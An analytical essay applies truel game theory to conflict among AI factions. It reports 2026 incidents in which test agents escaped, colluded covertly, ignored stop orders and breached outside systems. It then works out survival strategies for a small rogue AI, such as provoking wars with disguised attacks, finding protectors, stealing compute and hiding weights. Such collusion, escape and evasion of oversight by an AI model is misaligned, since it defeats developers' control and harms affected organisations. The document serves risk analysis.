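Cole found no significant trend in how often players attacked the stronger opponent as they gained practice over 13 sessions of 36 games.

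### A model that predicted the aim but not the survivors

Cole was testing a model that he had developed with James Phillips. It assumes that players attack each opponent in proportion to the threat it poses, and that they sharpen this judgement by thinking about who is likely to attack whom. In the first round, when everyone has the same number of points, it comes down to a short formula. If a player's stronger opponent removes x points per attack and the weaker one removes y, the player attacks the stronger one with probability

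xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ).

The exponent m is 2 for a player who does no further reflection and doubles with each round of reflection. For example, with x = 6 and y = 4, the probability is 69 percent when m is 2 and 84 percent when m is 4.

After Cole fitted the amount of reflection to the data, the model's predictions for the first round were close to the observed attacks but still failed a strict statistical test. Its predictions of who would survive were much worse. In games with 8, 6 and 4, it gave C a 52 percent chance of winning, but C won 26 percent of the time. In games with 9, 6 and 3, it gave C a 67 percent chance, but C won 11 percent of the time. It also predicted that only 2 percent of the games with 9, 6 and 3 would end without a survivor, but 69 percent did. In a contest with several rounds, therefore, knowing whom people attack first is little help in predicting who will survive.

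An earlier experiment by Cole gave some evidence of this. Players tended to target the stronger opponent, but the weakest player did not survive more often than the others.

Cole also ran games in which players could pass. If all the survivors passed three times in a row, they split the 100 points in proportion to what each had left. Players with equal strength took about 17 percent of their chances to pass, while those with strengths of 10, 6 and 2 took about 1 percent. C passed no more often than A or B, except in the most lopsided games. When Cole allowed alliances whose members divided their winnings by strength, 147 of the 153 formed at the first attempt were between B and C.

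### When the weakest can do as much harm as anyone

Hartman (1970), in *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel*, redefined strength as the number of points a player started with. Every attack removed one point, whoever made it. The game ended when one player ran out of points, and whoever had the most points left won. Forty groups of male undergraduates played six games each.

Overall, players aimed 77 percent of their attacks at the stronger opponent. The middle and weakest players usually attacked the strongest, but the strongest player was much less predictable. When it was well ahead of two similar opponents, as with 20, 9 and 7 points, it attacked the second strongest between 34 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the starting position, and the weakest the rest of the time.

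This choice is reasonable under Hartman's rules. Points measured how much damage a player could take, and the weakest player's attacks did as much damage as anyone's. The strongest player could expect both of the others to attack it, and it could eliminate one of them soonest by attacking the one with fewer points. Because the first elimination ended the game, a player in the lead also had reason to eliminate someone quickly.

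Being small helps a player only if it also makes the player less of a threat. In an ordinary truel, A spares C because C would be the less dangerous opponent in the duel that follows. Hartman's weakest player was easier to remove than the others but no less harmful while it lasted, so it did not have this protection.

Experience had a modest effect. Players attacked the stronger opponent less often in the first game than in the last four, and they did not improve further after the second game.

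### Equal players and the temptation to strike

In *An experimental simulation of an internation truel*, Willis and Long (1967) studied whether people fight when they can choose not to. They divided 72 people into 24 groups of three. In each of up to 50 rounds, a player could attack either opponent or neither. An attack always eliminated its target, who could make one more decision before leaving the game.

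A player attacked in three quarters of the groups, and almost half of the first attacks came in the second round. Every first attack set off at least one more within a round or two. No group ended with exactly two survivors. Occasionally one player won, but far more often either all three survived or none did.

Players never gained by attacking. Peaceful players succeeded half the time when players could see who had attacked them and knew how many rounds there would be, but always failed when players knew neither. Groups also made almost twice as many attacks when nobody could tell where an attack had come from.

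All the players were equally strong, so the experiment cannot show whether people aim at the strongest. It is relevant to the old argument about whether three players could all pass for ever, because a quarter of the groups kept the peace even though a single attack was enough to end it.

### Voting out the strongest

The television quiz *The Weakest Link* is a version of the problem played for real money in front of an audience. Contestants answer questions to build a shared pot, and after each round they vote one player out. The last two compete for the whole pot.

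A strong player is useful in the early rounds because correct answers add to the pot, but later becomes the player most likely to win it. Contestants should therefore vote against weak players at first and against strong ones towards the end. The economist Steven Levitt relied on this reversal when he used the programme to study discrimination in *Testing Theories of Discrimination* (2004). He found that votes did shift this way during the game.

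With three contestants left, the vote is close to a truel, but it is worse for the best player. Suppose A, B and C win duels in proportion to strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If each votes against the stronger opponent, A gets two votes and B gets one, so A is certain to leave. In a random-order truel, A would still win 30 percent of the time. After A leaves, C beats B 40 percent of the time, which is 1.8 times its share of the total strength.

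In the original format, contestants have one reason to keep A, the strongest player, because the last two play another round to add money to the pot before they face each other. B has a 60 percent chance of beating C and a 43 percent chance of beating A, so B should keep A only if that would make the final pot at least 40 percent larger. C has a 40 percent chance of beating B and a 33 percent chance of beating A, so C should keep A if that would make the pot 20 percent larger.

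But a weak contestant must first reach the last three. For most of the game, the others gain more from a strong player's contributions than they lose from the added competition, so the weakest player is the obvious one to remove. A truel has no such stage because its players produce nothing together.

### Ten copies of a language model

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested language models on eight games, including a ten-player truel called Battle Royale. Ten copies of the same model played one another. Their hit rates ran from 35 to 80 percent in steps of five, and they fired in order from least to most accurate. Each was told to try to be the sole survivor and could shoot at an opponent or miss on purpose.

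The score was the percentage of turns on which a player aimed at its most accurate opponent. The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind those of 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Battle Royale score |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5, three versions | 19.5 to 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.0 |
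| GPT-4o | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.7 |

The lowest scores are no better than chance. A player that always shot at a random opponent would pick the best shot one time in nine at the start, one time in two with three players left, and every time in the final duel. If each stage lasted about equally long, this player would score about 31. The results also varied a lot between runs. Llama 3.1 70B's score had a standard deviation of 26 points over five runs, so small differences between models mean little.

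### Is the best shot the right target?

A high score shows that a model could identify the most accurate opponent and chose to fire at it, but not necessarily that it played well. In Archetti's analysis of contests with more than three players, most players do better to aim at someone just weaker than themselves.

The same problem arises under the rules of Battle Royale. Suppose the last four players hit 80, 75, 70 and 65 percent of their shots, and the 70 percent player shoots next. If it eliminates the strongest player, it becomes the middle player of three, and the 75 percent player fires at it next. Solving the truel that follows gives it a 5 percent chance of winning. If it eliminates the weakest player instead, it becomes the weakest of three. The other two then fire at each other while it passes, and its chance of winning is 75 percent. The benchmark would count the first choice as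 correct and the second as an error.

The scoring rule also mishandles deliberate missing. Huang and colleagues describe a game in which players 7, 8 and 10 were left and it was player 7's turn. They point out that player 7 should have missed on purpose and left player 8 to fire at player 10, but it fired at player 10 itself. If the players are numbered in order of increasing hit rate, these three hit with 65, 70 and 80 percent of their shots. Player 7 would then win 72 percent of the time by missing and 39 percent by firing at player 10. Because player 10 was the best shot, the scoring rule rewards the move that the study gives as an example of bad play.

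Player 8 then shot itself, which is clearly a mistake. GPT-3.5, the model in this example, did not understand the game well. A high score on the benchmark could come from good strategy or from a simple habit of shooting at the largest number. The benchmark also measures only where the players aimed, not how often the weakest survived.

In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition to stop it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 abandoned Gemini, its ally, after o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. o3 then eliminated Claude and won.

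That is only one game, but in it models combined against a leader without anyone telling them to. The coalition did not help the weakest player. The player that organised it won, and the ally it had recruited was soon out of the game, a danger for any weak partner once the common enemy is defeated.

### How much bad aim costs the weakest

People and the better models of 2024 usually, but not always, aimed at the strongest opponent. To see how this affects C, we can put the observed rates into a random-order truel with marksmanship of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The experiments had different rules, so the results in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts.

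| How the players aim | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the stronger opponent | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| As in Cole's first round, with strengths of 8, 6 and 4 | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| At the stronger opponent 77 percent of the time, Hartman's average | 36.4% | 33.3% | 30.2% |
| As in Cole's second round, with strengths of 8, 6 and 4 | 41.7% | 35.8% | 22.6% |
| At random | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

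If players aim as Cole's students did in the first round, C still wins about one and a half times its share but is no longer the favourite. Its advantage almost disappears if they aim as the students did in the second round.

C's chance of winning depends far more on whom A and B target than on whom C targets. If A and B always aim at each other and C picks its targets at random, C wins 36.3 percent of the time, less than a percentage point below its best. If C always picks the right target while A and B pick at random, C wins only 23 percent of the time.

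## What is known about conflict among several AI factions

The survival of a minor rogue system, like that of C in a truel, would depend mostly on whom its stronger rivals attacked. No published study appears to apply truels directly to AI factions, but researchers have debated most of the conditions the models require, and the events of 2026 add some evidence.

### How many strong factions there are

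Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models and keep these models closed, so outsiders can use them but cannot download them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In a ranking from 1 September 2026, reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models hold the top four places and open-weight models the next four.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days they took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Public tests may understate the lag, though. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag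 of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't access.

These figures do not translate directly into shares of strength. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months, which implies that the closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If marksmanship were proportional to task length, the best open-weight model would have 57 percent of the leader's marksmanship. But a faction's strength would also depend on its computing power, which limits how many copies of its models it can run.

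Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in the study, up from 40 percent in 2019. About 75 percent of the total computing power studied was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power, and companies have built a great deal more since.

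The number of strong players depends on who counts as a faction. If the American companies are separate players, there are several strong ones. If their government can direct them all, and computing power decides the outcome, the United States may be dominant and would then have no equal to distract it from a minor rogue system.

A company and its models may not form a single faction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Open-weight models are not a single faction, because the people who run them do not act together.

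### Would the strongest fight each other?

The leading AI companies are rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals.

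In August, OpenAI paused some of its work. Anthropic did not follow then, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. The next month, Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might struggle to agree.

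Competition among AI companies is more like a race than a fight. A company that trains a better model takes customers from all its competitors, much as a contestant who puts in more effort gains on all the others, rather than choosing one competitor to eliminate. The closest equivalent to shooting at a chosen opponent is the United States' effort, since 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China. This fits the strategy of targeting the strongest opponent, but a government is doing it, and it slows China without eliminating it as a competitor.

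*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, the systems want the same thing but fail to act together. In conflict, they want different things and harm each other. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete.

In a truel, conflict among the strong players protects C. Miscoordination could also protect a minor rogue system, if every strong faction wanted it gone but left the work to another. Collusion among the strong factions could help or hurt the rogue system, depending on whether they let it join or shut it out.

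Simple programs may already collude without an agreement. Hammond and colleagues discuss a case study of the German retail petrol market, where economists led by Stephanie Assad found that when two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut each other. These programs competed every day for years, however, and a faction that can destroy its rival in one attack may have no later rounds to consider.

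### Why the strongest might make a deal

Fighting wastes resources, so two rational opponents should usually be able to find a division that both prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon set out this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose A would beat B 60 percent of the time, and each would lose resources worth a tenth of what they are fighting over. A can then expect a net 50 percent from fighting, and B 30 percent. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 percent.

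Fearon gave three reasons why a war might happen anyway. The opponents may exaggerate their strength and disagree about who would win, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. The third reason applies to a standard truel, where only the sole survivor wins anything, but not to factions that want computing power, money or territory, which they can divide.

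AI systems might also keep promises more easily than people do. The AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) explains how this could work in a game where each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf. The programs can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate.

If both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, both cooperate. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then not cooperate. But two equally cooperative programs would fight if their code differed. Oesterheld has proposed a more robust program, which cooperates unconditionally a small fraction of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

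Today's AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. Nobody can reliably tell from a large neural network's weights what it will do, and a faction would also have to prove that the system it had shown was the one it was running. Deals that depend on reading code are possible in principle, but nobody has demonstrated one between the systems of rival developers.

In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), misaligned American and Chinese AI systems make a deal to design a joint successor. Their governments expect it to enforce a peace treaty, but it actually pursues the goals of both systems, weighted by the power each holds.

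*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's variation on *AI 2027*, describes rogue systems that copy themselves and spread from mid-2026. They cause repeated crises, which push the great powers to cooperate earlier and more sincerely than in the original.

This scenario points to a real difference from a truel, though scenarios are not evidence of what would happen. In a truel, C harms only the player it aims at, whereas a rogue system that keeps causing trouble for everybody gives the stronger players a common enemy, even if it is much weaker than they are.

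### Whose side would a misaligned system take?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects misaligned systems to side with one another. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagined twenty superintelligences, systems far more capable than any human, with different goals. He thought they would naturally cooperate with each other and exclude humanity, because people could not take part in agreements that depend on understanding the other side's code.

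If he is right, a war between misaligned factions is unlikely to save anyone weaker. A minor rogue system may not be able to join the agreement. If it were too weak to understand the strongest systems' code, it would be excluded for the same reason as humanity.

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that such alliances would hold. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argued that collusion becomes harder as more systems have to take part and as they differ more in what they know and do. On this view, misaligned systems need not side with anyone, and may not even be able to recognise each other as potential allies.

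*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers whether a misaligned system might side with people. A system too weak to seize power may have little time to act, since developers are likely to replace it with a stronger model that has different goals. It might therefore do better to help people in return for payment, but it would have to believe they will pay. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned Chinese system makes a deal with an American system that still serves people, betraying its own side for a share of the resources in space.

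The best evidence so far comes from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when its models got out of a test environment. OpenAI's later report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) that were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. They then shared discoveries, divided the work and began to call themselves a "swarm". Some put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. One had doubts about attacking an outside company but went ahead after another agent told it to.

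Some agents in the group interfered with each other and ignored requests to stop. Others read the messages and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to keep private data from being transferred.

The incident shows that AI systems can start working together without anyone intending it, which counts against the idea that collusion needs careful planning. But most of the agents were copies of a single model, and the rest came from the same company. They were working on similar problems and had nothing to fight over, so they were much more alike than the rival factions in any of these arguments. Some agents still refused, which shows that even near-copies do not always take the same side.

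### Can aligned factions copy a rogue system's strategy?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect a rogue system to get no more than its share. He considered the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, is useful whatever one's final goals are.

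If people control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned systems control 1 percent, people could hope to keep about 99 percent of the influence. The unaligned systems' chance-to-share ratio would be about 1.

Christiano was drawing on a result by the researcher Jessica Taylor about games in which equally placed players divide a fixed total. She showed that a coalition with a large enough majority can secure most of the total whatever the others do, and that a minority cannot guarantee itself any substantial part.

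Taylor's result requires the majority to act together, however, and A and B in a truel do not. Copying C by firing into the air would not help A, because B would still shoot at A. If the people and aligned systems with 99 percent of the resources belong to several hostile factions, the result does not apply to them either.

Christiano also listed ways in which the assumption could fail even if people did act together.

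- It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose success is easy to measure, and human values are not like that.
- Parties with simple goals may find it easier to coordinate.
- People have to stay alive and keep their judgement while they work out what they want, which an unaligned system may not need to do.
- An unaligned system can threaten to destroy things that people value. The total is then no longer fixed, and the party that cares less about the damage has the stronger position.

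In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, one of the main critics of the idea, objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects its users' wishes may have to respect their mistakes too, while an unaligned system exploits those mistakes. People also cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would understand the value of resources as well as any unaligned system, and would acquire them for its users while leaving them in control. But he accepted that people might neglect the long-term future, and he added to his list of exceptions that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

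The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that even if people learn to build AI that does what they want, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" ones that favour growth and power for their own sake, because pursuing anything else leaves less time to compete.

Because of these exceptions, a rogue system can gain more than its share even if the stronger parties don't fight each other, as long as it is better than they are at turning resources into influence.

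### Would anyone find and remove a small rogue system?

A rogue system can benefit from conflicts among its rivals only if it survives long enough. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered systems that escape human control, copy themselves and earn money to buy more computing power. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these systems. METR still gave a specific test for this danger lower priority than tests of models' general ability to act on their own.

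In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a test with 86 tasks that covered obtaining resources, copying a model out of its developer's systems, setting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but all were improving quickly, and those models are now far out of date.

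The incidents of 2026 show how long AI systems can break the rules before anyone understands what is happening. OpenAI dates the first message between its agents to 12 May. One of its teams saw some of this activity in late May. But the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant, and the tests resumed.

The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. On 19 July, 68 days after the first message, a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training.

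Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American company's model, but the model's safety restrictions got in the way, so it switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Full control over a model can therefore matter more in an emergency than the model's strength.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

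Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The company had told them they had no internet access, and they mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model stopped after recognising that its target was real, but an older one continued. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of a problem in its review. It also temporarily halted training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

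In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's improvements since July were not enough to prevent it. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes this time, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

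OpenAI paused training again. In November, it announced that it now trained its most advanced models without an internet connection and could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

Detection time fell from weeks to minutes in one summer, once a developer knew what to look for. But these were the easiest cases to end, because the models were still running on computers that their developers could switch off, and none had set itself up elsewhere. The incidents are therefore useful for estimating how long a rogue system might go unnoticed, but of very little use for estimating how hard it would be to remove an independent one.

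OpenAI reports that the response also led to significant costs and delays to its research. A company that stops to make sure its systems are safe makes everyone safer, but it alone loses the time and money while its competitors carry on. Each strong faction therefore has a reason to leave a small problem for later, even if it is not fighting anyone.

Open-weight models make containment even harder because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people are running. OpenAI expects open-weight models to soon match the abilities of the models involved in its incident, and a lag of a few months leaves little time to prepare.

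Governments have so far moved more slowly than the companies. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

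However, the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Even if it does, a fine can make developers more careful but cannot stop a system that no developer controls.

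## The position of a minor rogue system, worked through

In this section, each player in the truel is an AI faction. A faction's strength is the computing power it can use, plus what it can obtain with that power, such as money, weapons and people willing to act for it. A hit destroys or captures a faction. Suppose a minor rogue system has 2 percent of the total strength and larger powers hold the rest. The figures below illustrate how the models behave and are not forecasts.

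The truel is a weak model of this situation in several ways. It assumes that the rogue's chance of destroying an opponent with a single attack is about a twenty-fifth of that of a power with 49 percent of the strength. A small system might have no chance of doing this to a state with hundreds of data centres, or a much better chance if it could make a biological weapon. A rogue system with copies in many places would also be hard to eliminate with a single attack.

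A rogue system also depends on chips and electricity that people supply. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers a war between AI systems that makes the environment uninhabitable for humans. A rogue system that still needed people to run its power stations would gain little from surviving such a war.

### If the powers fight each other

Suppose two equal powers, with 49 percent each, are at war and ignore the rogue. It then has to beat only the winner, which it does with probability

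2/(49 + 2) = 3.9 percent,

almost twice its share. If four equal powers fight one another, each has 24.5 percent, and the rogue's chance rises to 2/(24.5 + 2), or about 7.5 percent.

The second figure holds only if the four powers are exactly equal. If they differ slightly and all of them know it, the weakest power attacks the rogue at each stage until only two powers are left, just as the weakest of three near-equals attacks a small fourth player. The rogue lasts that long about 51 percent of the time, so its chance of winning falls to 3.8 percent, and extra powers no longer help it.

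The rogue's chance also depends on how strong the winner is when the war ends. If the winner takes over the loser's computers intact, the rogue faces a single power with 98 percent of the strength and wins 2 percent of the time, the same as its share. It does even worse if captured systems keep fighting for their captor as separate players, like the converts in the contest of opinions that Toral and Amengual studied. Under those rules, a player with 2 percent of the strength beats two with 49 percent each only 0.3 percent of the time. If the winner instead loses half its strength in the war, the rogue's chance is 7.5 percent.

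### If they combine, or wear each other down

If each side's chance of winning equals its share, the rogue beats the two powers combined 2 percent of the time. That figure treats the alliance as a single player that one hit can destroy. If the rogue has to eliminate the powers one after the other while both attack it, its chance is 0.08 percent. Under Lanchester's square law the rogue is certain to lose, because the ratio of the alliance's fighting strength to the rogue's is 98² to 2², or 2,401 to 1.

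A war of attrition between the powers helps the rogue only if they are almost perfectly matched. If the rogue has 4 percent and the two powers split the other 96, the rogue can beat the survivor under the square law only when the gap between the powers is less than 4²/96, or about 0.17 percentage points. A rogue with 2 percent needs a gap below 0.04 points.

Under the linear law, a rogue with 4 percent can win if the gap between its two larger rivals is no more than 4 points. If every gap from 0 to 20 points were equally likely, the rogue would win 20 percent of the time under the linear law and less than 1 percent under the square law. Nobody knows which law, if either, would describe a war between AI factions, but the answer matters more to a small faction than to a large one.

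### How likely war has to be

So far we have assumed that the powers are certain to fight. Suppose instead that they go to war with probability q, and remove the rogue if they stay at peace. Between two equal powers, the rogue's chance of winning is then 3.9 percent multiplied by q, which is more than its 2 percent share only if q is above about 51 percent.

For a rogue with share s, the break-even probability is (1 + s)/2, which is at least one half however small the rogue is.

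| If the powers fight | Rogue's chance of winning | Break-even probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal powers | 3.9% | 51% |
| Four exactly equal powers | 7.5% | 27% |
| Four slightly unequal powers | 3.8% | 52% |
| Two equal powers, winner loses half its strength | 7.5% | 27% |
| Two equal powers, winner captures the loser's strength | 2.0% | Never better than its share |

The condition that war be more likely than not is hard to meet. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than 40 years without fighting each other directly. But their rivalry also shows that rivals can stay at peace without acting together. If peace left the rogue with a 1 percent chance instead of none, the break-even probability of war would fall to about 34 percent.

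The rogue may also be able to make war more likely. In a truel, C benefits from a fight that A and B already have reason to start. A rogue system that can disguise its attacks could set two powers against each other. Under these assumptions, each extra percentage point of war probability is worth 0.04 points to the rogue. The gain is small, but a system that expects to be removed in peacetime has little to lose by trying.

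Attribution would be the weak point. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran that year. Analysts and current and former US officials played members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible.

The players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, requiring moves to pre-empt further Chinese action around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, so if they had wrongly blamed China, they would have mobilised against the partner they needed. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, which would draw effort away from the rogue AI even if they correctly blamed it for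 the attack.

US and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### The rogue as a common target

A truel protects C because A and B each want to be the only survivor. Aligned factions may not want that. An American and a Chinese system that each served its own people could both continue to exist, whereas a system hostile to everyone would leave nothing for either side. The rogue would then be the opponent that both powers least want to win, which is the reverse of C's position.

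Bossert and colleagues' results for players who never miss show that the rogue never wins if A and B both dislike it most and the players fire in turn over more than one round. The rogue must dislike one of A and B less than the other. That player is the common non-antagonist, the one neither opponent dislikes most, and it survives alone.

Among players who can miss, hostility to the rogue may not be enough to make it the first target. Suppose A values its own victory at 1, B's at v and the rogue's at 0. If A destroys B first, it goes on to beat the rogue 96 percent of the time, for an expected value of 0.96. If A destroys the rogue first, it has an even chance of beating B, for an expected value of (1 + v)/2. Attacking the rogue first is therefore better for A only if v is above 0.92.

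In other words, the rogue is the better target for A only if the drop in value from B's victory to the rogue's is about twelve times as large as the drop from A's own victory to B's. People who expected the rogue to kill everyone might well see such a gap, but those who expected it to steal money and cause blackouts would not. If the rogue had 10 percent of the strength, it would become the better target once v was above 0.64. The common-target argument is therefore weakest when the rogue is small, which is also when removing it would be easiest.

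The argument is stronger if A and B can stop fighting once they have removed the rogue. Many of the things people want resources for, such as health and safety, do not require owning the whole world. If A valued half the world at more than 96 percent of the value of the whole, A would not gain even from a surprise attack on B that was sure to succeed. A faction that wanted as much territory as possible would still be tempted to attack.

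Knowing that A is aligned does not tell us which kind of faction it is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that systems aligned to their users should both cooperate and compete, as people do. AI could help opponents find settlements and monitor agreements, but rivalry may also lead each side to adopt it for an advantage, and conflicts could then spread faster and further. An aligned system working for a government will help it defeat a rival if that is what the government wants.

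Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that a misaligned system might have to contend with other misaligned systems as well as with people, who would probably have AI tools for detecting and containing it. In a truel, by contrast, no player weaker than C competes for the same position.

### Overlooked, courted or growing

Even if every faction would prefer the rogue gone, it might escape attention, find a protector or grow while the others are busy.

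The powers need not ignore the rogue completely. If two equal powers at war each aim a tenth of their attacks at the rogue, its chance of winning a truel falls only from 3.9 to 3.5 percent. Each would have to aim half its attacks at the rogue to reduce that chance to the rogue's share. The rogue can withstand much less attention in a contest of attrition. Under the square law, when the powers are equal and the rogue splits its fire evenly between them, they destroy the rogue first if each aims more than about 2 percent of its fire at it.

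A small faction may also be useful as an ally. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, adding the rogue's 2 percent to one side of an evenly matched war raises that side's chance from 50 to 51 percent. If the larger side always wins, the same 2 percent decides the war. The rogue is therefore most valuable as an ally when the two sides are closest in strength, although its partner may turn on it after they win.

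*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario, describes how a rogue system might find protectors. It was written with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the United States orders the shutdown of Agent-4, a misaligned American system. But Agent-4 has already copied itself abroad, and it offers itself to dozens of governments as protection against American dominance. More than a dozen begin to use it because they fear being left behind, though they do not fully trust it.

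Agent-4 and its ally, China's leading AI system, estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They then make a deal with the aligned American system that gives them three quarters of the resources in space. The American side would probably win a war, but it cares about the people who would die and does not want to risk losing everything. The two misaligned systems are less afraid of destruction, so they can demand more than they could win by force.

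The scenario shows one way a weaker party could get more than its share without anyone fighting. It is less useful as a guide to minor rogues, because the Chinese system controls much of its country's military technology and Agent-4 has the help of several states. A system with 2 percent of the strength and no hosts would have much less to threaten anyone with.

Growth could change the rogue's prospects more than either of these. The basic truel keeps every player's strength fixed, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's equations describe isolated forces without reinforcements. But a rogue system could steal computing power, buy it or persuade others to provide it while the powers fight.

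Suppose the rogue doubles its strength before the war ends and the winner is no stronger than before. Its chance of beating the winner is then 4/(49 + 4), or 7.5 percent, the same as if it had faced four equal powers instead of two. The break-even probability of war falls from 51 to 27 percent. A second doubling raises its chance of beating the winner to 14 percent, and the rogue would need between four and five doublings in all to match the winner's strength.

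If a rogue doubles its strength from 4 percent in a war of attrition under the square law, the largest gap between the powers that it can tolerate rises from 0.17 to 0.67 percentage points, so the powers would still have to be very closely matched.

Growth improves the rogue's chance only if it outpaces the growth of the powers. If the winner doubles its computing power too, the rogue's chance returns to 3.9 percent. The rogue can grow because the powers ignore it, but growth can end that neglect, as it does for a small fourth player among near-equals.

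### Existing without winning

If two powers fight each other and ignore the rogue, it is certain to be one of the last two factions, but it wins less than 4 percent of the time. An AI system can also survive without being a contestant. For example, a copy of its weights on a disconnected disk is safe as long as nobody finds it, but it controls nothing.

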